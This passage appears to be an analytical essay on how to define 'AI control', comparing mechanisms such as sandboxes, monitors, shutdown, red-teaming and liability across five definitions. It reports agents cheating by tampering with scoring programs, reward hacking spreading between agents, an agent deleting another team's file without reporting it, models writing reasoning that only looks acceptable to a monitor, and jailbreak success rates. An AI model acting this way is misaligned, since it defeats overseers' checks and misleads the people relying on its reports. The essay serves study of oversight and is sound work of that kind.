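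Developers can't enforce such limits on computers they don't run, so the companion report assigns part of the work to deployers and cloud platforms. It quotes Huawei Cloud's advice to users of the agent framework OpenClaw "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

Input and output filters score a text and block it if the score is above a threshold. Even accurate filters can produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 9 of them and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 100 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are mistakes. A higher threshold would reduce these mistakes but let more harmful requests through. A related method protects reliability by withholding an answer, or passing the question to a person, when the system's confidence in the answer is too low.

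Safety rules for agents had only modest effects in ControlBench, the test by Li, Feng and Sun. Agents made progress in 60 to 63 percent of the tasks that involved extracting hidden instructions, with or without the rules.

Monitoring can cover a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and internal activity. Written reasoning is convenient because people can read it, but the Singapore Consensus warns that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, language models have presented a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint. Developers can also make a monitor less reliable by training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable.

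For agents that remember earlier sessions, a monitor can compare current behaviour with behaviour at the time of approval. An agent that passed every test in March may behave differently by June because of what it has stored since. The companion report recommends running the monitor independently of the agent, checking new information before the agent stores it, and keeping copies of the agent's memory so that people can restore an earlier version.

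Interruption can be partial or complete. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which the companion report describes, uses a "containment ladder" that reduces an agent's tool calls per minute after mild anomalies, isolates it from sensitive resources after more serious ones, and stops it completely after critical ones. Singapore's media regulator recommends placing the stop mechanism in a part of the system that the agent can't alter. Stopping an agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, so Google Cloud proposes grouping them into bundles that people can reverse together. This works for edits to a document but not for an email that somebody has read.

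### Chips, procedures and incidents

Some chips can produce a trustworthy statement about who is running what, where and at what scale, without revealing the model or the data. Regulators, auditors and treaty partners could use these statements to check a company's promises. A statement makes an AI system safer only when someone acts on it, for instance when a data centre refuses to run a model that lacks the required statement.

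Organisational procedures often protect a system through people, for example by giving staff a clear way to report a worrying result. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked users to confirm consequential actions, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Missing procedures may explain some recent failures. According to the Singapore Consensus, established methods such as fine-tuning, red-teaming and monitoring would probably have prevented some of the past year's incidents, so the companies involved may have had the techniques but not applied them.

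Users can approve fewer actions individually without supervising an agent less. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents auto-approve actions more often, but also interrupt the agents more often.

Only some incident response counts as control. In September 2025, Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to use its Claude models for automated cyberattacks. Cutting off the users counts as control because it protected the system from further misuse. Warning the targets is just as important, but it falls outside the definition because it protects them without changing the AI system.

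### Five definitions side by side

The table applies five definitions to these mechanisms and to the hard cases below. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how people use the mechanism or the definition does not settle it. In the column for the narrow definition, "in" assumes that the designers built the mechanism to withstand the model.

| Mechanism | Broad | Engineering | Singapore Consensus | Manheim and Homewood | Narrow |
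|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | In: guides training and tests | Out: sets the target only | Out: development | Disputed: technical limit or policy | Out: model could ignore it |
| Data filtering | In: keeps out dangerous knowledge | Out: precedes operation | Out: development | In: technical, before use | Disputed: limits any model, but usually targets misuse |
| Preference training | In: makes harm less likely | Disputed: a loop, but it ends before use | Out: development | In: technical, before use | Out: assumed to have failed |
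| Activation steering | In: changes behaviour | Disputed: needs live measurement | Disputed: acts at runtime, but discussed under verification | In: technical, during use | Disputed: model might counteract it |
| Verification | Disputed: needs a consequence | Out: corrects nothing | Out: development | Disputed: technical, but only finds faults | Disputed: can support a barrier |
| Access limits and sandboxes | In: restrict actions | Out: fixed limits measure nothing | Out: development | In: technical, during use | In: restrict any model |
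| Input and output filters | In: block harmful text | Disputed: block, but may not correct | In: monitoring and intervention | In: technical, during use | In: can check an untrusted model |
| Monitoring | In: if an alarm leads to action | Disputed: half of a loop | In: core of the definition | Out: detection is oversight | In: can expose resistance |
| Interruption and shutdown | In: stop harm | In: correct a running system | In: intervention | In: act during use | In: if the model can't disable them |
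| Hardware statements | Disputed: need a consequence | Out: report only | In: listed under control | Disputed: technical, but serve inspectors | Out: check companies and states |
| Organisational procedures | In: people approve or stop actions | Disputed: some close a loop | Out: risk assessment | Disputed: routines in, board policy out | Disputed: depends on the procedure |
| Incident response | Disputed: repairs in, aid to victims out | Disputed: a slow loop | Out: societal resilience | Out: after use | Disputed: may come too late |
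| Red-teaming | Disputed: needs a consequence | Out: corrects nothing | Out: verification | Out: oversight | Disputed: tests the safeguards |
| Interpretability | Disputed: needs a consequence | Out: a sensor at most | Out: verification | Out: enables oversight | Disputed: may reveal bad aims |
| Liability law | Disputed: acts through incentives | Out: no direct correction | Out: policy, not technology | Out: oversight | Out: acts on companies |
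| Compute limits | Disputed: depends on purpose | Out: a fixed ceiling | Disputed: hardware is in two chapters | Disputed: technical caps in, laws out | Disputed: weaken a model, but may not contain it |
| Decision not to deploy | In: if a safety rule requires it | Out: nothing is running | Out: risk assessment | Out: governance | Disputed: model may run internally |

Only interruption and shutdown count as control under all five definitions. Whether sandboxes count depends on the definition. They are a standard safeguard against a model that may resist, but the Singapore Consensus discusses them under development rather than control because people build them into a system before releasing it. A company that reported only what counts as control under the Singapore definition would leave out sandboxes, one of its strongest protections.

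### Red-teaming and interpretability

*Out of Control* counts both red-teaming and interpretability research as control, although neither changes a system by itself. It adds that control through interpretability often means using an understanding of the model to enable other controls. Manheim and Homewood class red-teaming as oversight and regard interpretability as one of the things that make oversight possible. They compare such tools to a car's speedometer, which shows the driver the car's speed.

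Tests and interpretability tools should count as part of a control if people have arranged beforehand for a bad result to lead to a change in the system or its use. Similarly, a speedometer does not slow a car down by itself, but the same measurement can be part of a speed limiter.

Red-team tests work as a control only if developers act on the results. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault, a red team finds 70 percent of these faults, and developers fix 90 percent of those it finds. The share of models released with a serious fault falls from 20 percent to 7.4 percent. If a fixed release date leaves no time for repairs, the share stays at 20 percent no matter how many faults the red team finds.

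This condition also distinguishes two uses of interpretability. A monitor that reads the activations associated with deception and blocks suspicious answers is a control, whereas finding those activations only teaches researchers about the model. According to the Singapore Consensus, some developers have begun to monitor models' internal activity at runtime, though it is unclear how often such techniques do better than simpler ones.

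Without this condition, almost everything that AI researchers learn would count as AI control, because even a conversation at a conference may improve next year's model. Someone could still object that the condition is too strict, since it excludes a red team's findings that may improve next year's model without anyone having planned for that.

### Whose preferences?

Preference training clearly affects a model's answers, because it changes the model's parameters. It is harder to identify which property the training controls. Developers may use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, to make it more pleasant, or both in the same training run. If people reward answers that agree with them, the model can learn to flatter, which the Singapore Consensus links to mental health crises and suicide among users.

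Part of a training run can therefore be a control while another part works against it, so the test should apply to the behaviour that developers reward, not to the technique. The description "We rewarded refusals to help with weapons, and tested whether refusals became more common" specifies a property, how training was meant to produce it, and the evidence collected, whereas "We trained the model on human preferences" doesn't identify any property.

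### Liability law

A company that must pay for the harm its AI system does has a reason to make the system safer. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident from *p* to *q*. The accident would cause a loss *L*, of which the company expects to pay a share *s*. A company that cares only about money will buy the safeguard if

*s*(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*

If a safeguard costs €2 million and lowers the probability of a €100 million loss from 5 to 1 percent, a company that expects to pay for the whole loss reduces its expected payment by €4 million, so it buys the safeguard. If it expects to pay only a quarter of the loss, the reduction is €1 million, so it does not.

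*Out of Control* includes legislation in its top layer, as a control that guides behaviour. Manheim and Homewood put liability under oversight because it applies after the harm occurs. The companion report expresses hope that insurance and liability will encourage safer practices, but notes that methods for pricing agents' failures and deciding who is responsible are still at an early stage. Companies therefore have only a rough idea of *s*, *p* and *L* in the formula.

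Liability can affect an AI system, but only through a company's free choice. The company might buy the safeguard, take out insurance, or leave the market, because the law sets a price without specifying what must change in the AI system. It is more useful to call liability an incentive to adopt controls, and to count any safeguard the company then installs as the control. A legal duty to build in a stop function does specify the change, so it counts as control under the broad definition for the same reason that a company's own rule would.

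### Compute limits

Whether a cap on an agent's computing power or actions counts as control depends on its purpose. A limit of ten actions a minute is a control if the operator sets it so that people can keep up with the agent. The same limit does not count if the operator sets it to save electricity, even though it may make the agent equally safe.

A ceiling on the computing power used to train a model is harder to classify, because it can work only by making the model less capable. The Singapore Consensus argues that risk grows with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems with all three are the hardest to control. A robotic lawnmower has a lot of autonomy but little of the other two, so it is easy to control. Sandboxes limit autonomy and unlearning limits generality. Using a weaker model for simple tasks limits intelligence, and a training ceiling is meant to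 do the same.

The ceiling on computing power therefore has a property and a route, but the evidence is weaker because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount. A ceiling may also stop some models from being built, leaving no AI system for it to keep safe. It may still protect the public from what those models would have done, but it does so as a policy about which systems should exist.

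### Deciding not to deploy

Once a company has trained a model, keeping it unreleased is an effective way to protect people from it. The control mechanism is the rule behind that decision, such as a requirement to withhold any model that exceeds a set level of risk, and not the single decision itself. American guidance on AI risk recommends explicit "go/no-go" approval of this kind. Cancelling a release because a competitor's product is better doesn't count as control, even if the cancelled model was dangerous.

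The companion report covers such decisions under two principles. It places the developer's approval under validated deployment and places under interruptibility the European Union's requirement that an overseer be able to decide not to use a system. The overseer's decision is closer to control in the other four senses because the overseer can make it while the system is in service.

A model that is "not deployed" may still be in use inside the company. Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, to write code, build new models and check the safety of others. A rule that only prevents public release allows this work, so the company also needs access limits, monitoring and a way to stop the model on the company's own computers.

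## Whether one definition can cover all three properties

Under the test in the previous section, a mechanism counts as AI control if it protects the safety, reliability or robustness of an AI system. Protecting one property has to be enough, because hardly any mechanism protects all three. But a system can have one property without the others, and improving one sometimes damages another, so a company can have many controls that meet this definition and still run an unsafe system.

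### How the properties come apart

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to stop payments to anyone who fails to answer a letter. The system reliably does what the office intended, but it is harmful because some of the people it cuts off can't buy food. Making it more reliable would increase the harm, since it now misses a few people who didn't answer, and they still get paid.

A delivery robot might have the opposite problem. It halts whenever it can't interpret its camera image, which happens five times in an average street, so it never hits anyone but delivers late. The robot is safe only where standing still is harmless. If it stops on a tram line, it is a hazard. An aircraft's autopilot has no equivalent of standing still, so its safety requires a good deal of reliability.

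A route planner can be robust but have the wrong aim. Suppose one is designed to save drivers time, and it sends lorries past a primary school. It copes with snow, roadworks and gaps in the map. When residents report imaginary traffic jams to divert the lorries, it detects that the reports are false and ignores them, so its robustness helps prevent the residents from correcting it.

If protecting any one property is enough to make a mechanism a control, the planner's detector for false reports qualifies, even though it keeps the lorries outside the school. It would be odd to call that a success of AI control. The definition works better if safety has priority, so that a mechanism for reliability or robustness counts only if it does not foreseeably make unacceptable harm more likely. The drawback is that an engineer can no longer classify the detector by examining it alone, and has to know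 what the planner does to the street.

### One model, two tests

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did very well on one test of its conduct and poorly on another. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Cheating here includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

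The other test measures whether a model admits that it does not know something. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described the original version. The model answers difficult factual questions without any tools, under instructions to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

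incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

so it leaves out the questions that the model got right. For GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59 percent.

| | Gray Swan's cheating test | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ordinary work for an agent | Factual questions, without tools |
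| Failure | The agent cheats | The model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined |
| Percentage of what | All runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | Questions the model did not answer correctly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 59% |

The two percentages can't be compared directly, and a hallucination rate of 59 percent does not mean that most of the model's answers are wrong. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has greater factual accuracy on this test. A model that answers 70 percent of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59 percent gives wrong answers to 59 percent of the remaining 30 percent, or about 18 percent of all questions. A model that knew only 10 percent of the answers and guessed half as often on the rest would be wrong on about 27 percent.

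Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy, at 79 percent, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8 percent. A model can get a low rate by declining the questions it would otherwise get wrong, or by declining almost everything, like the robot that keeps stopping. Jackson and colleagues combined right and wrong answers into a single index and found that a model that never answered would have come fourth out of 36.

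Results also depend on who measures and how. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for the earlier GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, which OpenAI changed to 2 percent within about three hours. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Even 4.2 percent is so far below 59 percent that the two tests can hardly be measuring the same thing.

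Neither test shows whether good conduct is robust. Testing that requires changing the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that did this with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. If the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the teammates who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. An agent's low rate of cheating when it works alone is therefore weak evidence that it will rarely cheat in a team.

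### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, gives the broad definition its best support, though her subject is engineering in general. Engineers traditionally explained accidents as chains of failures and tried to prevent them by making each part more reliable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson objects that accidents also happen when every part works.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The sensors and the software both did what their designers had specified, but the design had no way to enforce the constraint that the engines must keep running until the craft has landed.

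Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents result from inadequate enforcement of constraints on a system's behaviour. A physical barrier, a program, a procedure, a regulator or an organisation's culture can all help to enforce a constraint. A control action can go wrong in four ways:

- Nobody gives a command that safety requires.
- Somebody gives a command that is unsafe.
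- A command that would otherwise be safe comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- An action stops too soon or goes on too long.

The lander's shutdown command came too early. An AI agent makes the same kind of mistake if it deletes the old copy of a database before it finishes writing the new one. We can identify the missing constraint without knowing whether the agent misread its instructions, was tricked or had aims of its own.

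This leads to an argument for the broad definition with three premises:

- Harm follows when constraints on a system are not enforced, whatever the reason.
- The same mechanisms often enforce several constraints.
- Regulators and operators need one term for those mechanisms.

Leveson's account supports the claim about harm but does not fully support the broad definition. Leveson insists that safety and reliability are different properties and that neither implies the other. The lander, for example, was lost even though its parts were reliable. Taken strictly, the account supports defining AI control as enforcing safety constraints, with reliability and robustness included only where their absence would lead to harm. On that view, testing whether a chatbot recommends the same film twice would not be a control.

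A defender of the broad definition can answer that requirements for reliability and robustness are constraints too. "The same patient must get the same dose" (reliability) and "The dose must be right even if the scan is blurred" (robustness) have the same form as "The engines must run until landing". Enforcement can therefore cover more than preventing harm, but by the same reasoning it can also cover properties beyond these three.

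### Does the term exclude anything?

If every requirement counts as a constraint, almost any work on an AI system enforces one, and "AI control" becomes another name for AI safety or even for competent engineering.

The membership test excludes energy-saving measures, a hospital's general defences and research with no planned effect on any system. But it excludes few projects meant to make an AI system safer. A foundation that invited proposals for "AI control" in the broad sense would tell applicants very little about what it wanted to fund, and would receive plans to filter training data, red-team medical chatbots, design sandboxes and write staff manuals.

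The broad term "AI control" excludes more for someone who runs a system. The manager of a warehouse with a driverless forklift has to decide what to inspect this week, and most things about the forklift, such as its price, colour and battery contract, are not controls. A broad term can be useful even if it doesn't divide a research field into parts. Hospitals need the phrase "medical treatment", which covers surgery, tablets and physiotherapy, although no surgeon would use it to describe a specialism.

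So I would grant the objection for research and reject it for operations. 

### Shared mechanisms and hidden opponents

Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which somebody asked an agent to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A permission system that let agents delete only their own team's files would have prevented this. Like the program that checks outgoing mail, it would also work if the cause were a mix-up of names or an instruction planted by an attacker.

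A mechanism that enforces one constraint doesn't always enforce another. Vaid tested what happens when reviewers reject a cheat but other agents can still see it. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The review enforced the constraint against accepting bad work, but not the constraint against other agents learning from it. To enforce both, the operator would also have to keep the rejected work out of the shared record. The premise is only that mechanisms "often" serve several constraints, which is true, but people have to check each constraint separately.

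The more serious objection is that the broad definition includes controls that don't work against an agent that resists them. Suppose a company lists 12 controls on an agent, and 11 of them work only if the agent follows its instructions. The company has 12 controls under the broad definition, but only one that would work if the agent resisted.

Human opponents raise the same difficulty. Gray Swan gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons breaks a model's safeguards, and for GPT-6.2 Astra it is 2.9 percent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would succeed at least once with probability

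1 − 0.971⁵⁰ ≈ 0.77

Real attempts to get past a safeguard aren't independent, because an attacker may learn from each failure or keep hitting the same obstacle. Even so, a safeguard that protects well against a curious user may protect poorly against a persistent one.

The defender can rightly reply that this information belongs in a second column of the list, next to the name of each control. But in a summary for a board or a minister, that column is the first thing to be cut. A reader who then mistakes a resistant barrier for an ordinary precaution may spend too much on a second barrier. Mistaking an ordinary precaution for a resistant barrier is worse, because the reader may give a dangerous model access to things it should never reach. Some readers will make this second mistake, since researchers have used "AI control" in the narrow sense for three years.

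### Capability work under a safety label

The broad definition includes reliability, and making a model more capable usually makes it more reliable at many tasks. A company could therefore present its new, larger model as an advance in AI control.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied a version of this problem in *Safetywashing*, testing whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They scored the capabilities of several dozen models using the first principal component of the models' results on ordinary benchmarks, which is the single weighted combination that accounts for most of the differences between models. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

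The correlation with general capabilities was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and about as high for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. It was negative for other benchmarks, such as WMDP (about −0.9), which tests knowledge useful for making weapons and on which knowing less counts as safer. Ren and colleagues propose that safety research should aim at goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capabilities.

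For example, suppose that across many models, each extra point of capability goes with 0.8 extra points on a safety benchmark. A company's new model gains 10 points of capability and 9 points on the benchmark. We would expect 8 of those 9 points from the capability gain alone, so the company can credit its safety work with about one.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still measure something important. A model that misreads fewer prescriptions harms fewer patients, whatever made it better at reading. But the correlation suggests that ordinary competition will improve the score anyway, so a safety budget might do more good elsewhere. A negative correlation is a warning that the same progress is making another danger worse.

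Later evidence also suggests that the overlap depends on how finely a test separates the things it measures. TruthfulQA gives one score for truthfulness, while AA-Omniscience separates what a model knows from whether it admits ignorance. Jackson and colleagues found that overall intelligence did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. MiniMax M2, for example, did well on general intelligence but guessed often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did less well on general intelligence but was more reliable about facts. It therefore seems that Ren and colleagues could accept admitting ignorance as a separable goal.

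Firms that measure capability may still count a low hallucination rate as capability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the hallucination rate makes up 5 percent of the firm's Intelligence Index, with lower rates earning more. If GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 4 percent of the questions it could not answer instead of 59 percent, its index would rise by 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 points, even if it had learned no new facts. Another test in the index gives no credit for a task if the agent violates a guardrail while doing it. Anyone who used this index to check whether a safety measure was really capability work would therefore find some correlation because of how the index is built.

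Improving an agent's reliability can increase the total harm it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that worries about reliability and security are among the main barriers to the adoption of agents, so progress is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Suppose an agent does serious harm in 2 of every 10,000 tasks and businesses give it a million tasks a year, resulting in 200 incidents. If developers halve the rate and businesses trust the agent more and give it five million tasks a year, there will be 500 incidents. The extra tasks may well be worth the additional harm, but the developers can claim only to have reduced harm per task.

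The narrow definition is less exposed to this problem, because greater general capability does not help contain a model that resists, and it often makes containment harder. Under the broad definition, building a larger model that makes fewer mistakes can count as reliability work, and denying this would be artificial. A company that counts it this way should also have to report what else changed when the model became more capable.

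### What "ensure" cannot promise

If AI control had to guarantee that a system is safe, mathematical impossibility results might show that AI control is impossible. *Impossibility Results in AI* collects dozens of these results and concludes that limits on deduction rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. One of them, Rice's theorem, implies that no program can correctly determine in advance, for every program, whether it will do harm.

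The proof takes a few steps. Suppose such a perfect checker existed.

1. Take any program *T*, and write a new program *T*′ that first runs *T* in harmless isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, deletes a hospital's patient records.
2. *T*′ does harm exactly when *T* finishes.
3. By examining *T*′, the checker could therefore tell whether *T* finishes, and it could do this for any *T*.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every program. So the perfect checker does not exist.

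The result depends on strong assumptions. The programs can be any programs, with unlimited time and memory. The checker must always answer yes or no and never be wrong. It must also judge each program before it runs and can't interfere afterward. Developers can drop any of these assumptions, and each one they drop makes something useful possible.

A checker may be allowed to return "not sure", for example. Suppose it examines 900 harmless programs and 100 harmful ones, approves 600 of the harmless ones and rejects everything else. No harmful program gets through, but 300 harmless ones are also rejected. The same trade-off arises when a model declines a question it might have answered correctly.

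Developers can also limit the programs. A language model that stops after 1,000 tokens always finishes, so in principle someone could run it on every possible prompt and read the output. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens, which is too many to run. The survey treats this kind of obstacle separately, as intractability, because it comes from limited time and computing power rather than from logic.

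The easiest assumption to drop is that the checker can't interfere. If *T*′ runs on an account without permission to delete patient records, it can't delete them whether or not *T* finishes, so nobody has to predict what it will do. The theorem limits what people can know in advance about arbitrary programs, but they can still enforce a particular constraint on a particular program. The permission system can have faults of its own.

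The survey qualifies other results in similar ways. It lists the claim that AI systems cannot be made interruptible as unproven and as holding only under limited assumptions. Under the good regulator theorem, the simplest optimal controller must contain a model of the system it controls. But the survey points out that a controller can be good enough without being optimal. The theorem therefore does not rule out adequate control of a system too complex to model.

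"Ensure" is still not a good word for a definition. A proof that the probability of harm cannot be zero is compatible with a probability of one in a billion or one in three, so the theorems don't establish how likely harm is, which is what a hospital or a regulator most needs to know. "Keep" is compatible with every result discussed here if it means making harm less likely and holding it within a tolerable limit. A drafter who writes "ensure" should state how likely a failure is allowed to be.

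### Three ways to use the word

The remaining premise, that regulators and operators need one term, is the weakest of the three. The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight in Article 14 and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15 without a common term for them, and a company has to satisfy each requirement. Separate duties have an advantage, since a company can't use an excellent robustness result to make up for missing oversight. The case for a common term is stronger for operators. Someone on a night shift needs a single list of which measures are in place and who can change them, and an incident register has to accept reports before anyone knows the cause.

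Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to book appointments. The hospital trains its staff to spot odd bookings, checks every night that the agent treats identical requests the same way, and runs the agent in a sandbox it shouldn't be able to escape even if it tries. The hospital could describe these measures in three ways.

| Use of "control" | What the hospital reports | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
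| Keep the broad term | "We have three controls." | Fits risk management and gives one list | Hides which measure should hold if the agent resists |
| Reserve it for the narrow meaning | "We have one control and two other safety measures." | The word carries a definite claim | Conflicts with older uses in engineering and standards |
| Qualify it each time | "We have two controls against ordinary errors and one meant to hold even if the agent resists." | States the property and the opponent | Longer, and people drop the qualifiers |

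Reserving the word "control" for measures designed for resistant models would suit researchers who work on such models, and it causes little trouble within their own papers. It would fail as a general rule because risk managers will keep calling a painted line on a warehouse floor a control. It would also require another umbrella term for all other measures. "Safety measure" is the obvious candidate, but it could just as easily obscure the fact that a model is resisting or make capability work look like safety work.

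Watchmakers qualify the word "waterproof" by printing a depth on the dial, such as "50 metres", which gives buyers information that no definition of the word could. Similarly, any claim that an AI control works would have to state the property, the conditions and the opponent, if any. "Control" could still be used alone in inventories and registers, where its breadth is useful.

Even careful people drop qualifiers. The Singapore Consensus defines control as something that happens after development, yet its executive summary asks for "alignment/control methods" against AI that undermines oversight, as if the two were the same thing. Such a slip does little damage in a research agenda, but it could matter a great deal in a contract or a safety case, so I would insist on the longer phrase there. A hospital that buys a "controlled" agent should be able to find out, before booking any patients,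 whether the supplier has tested it only with benign requests.
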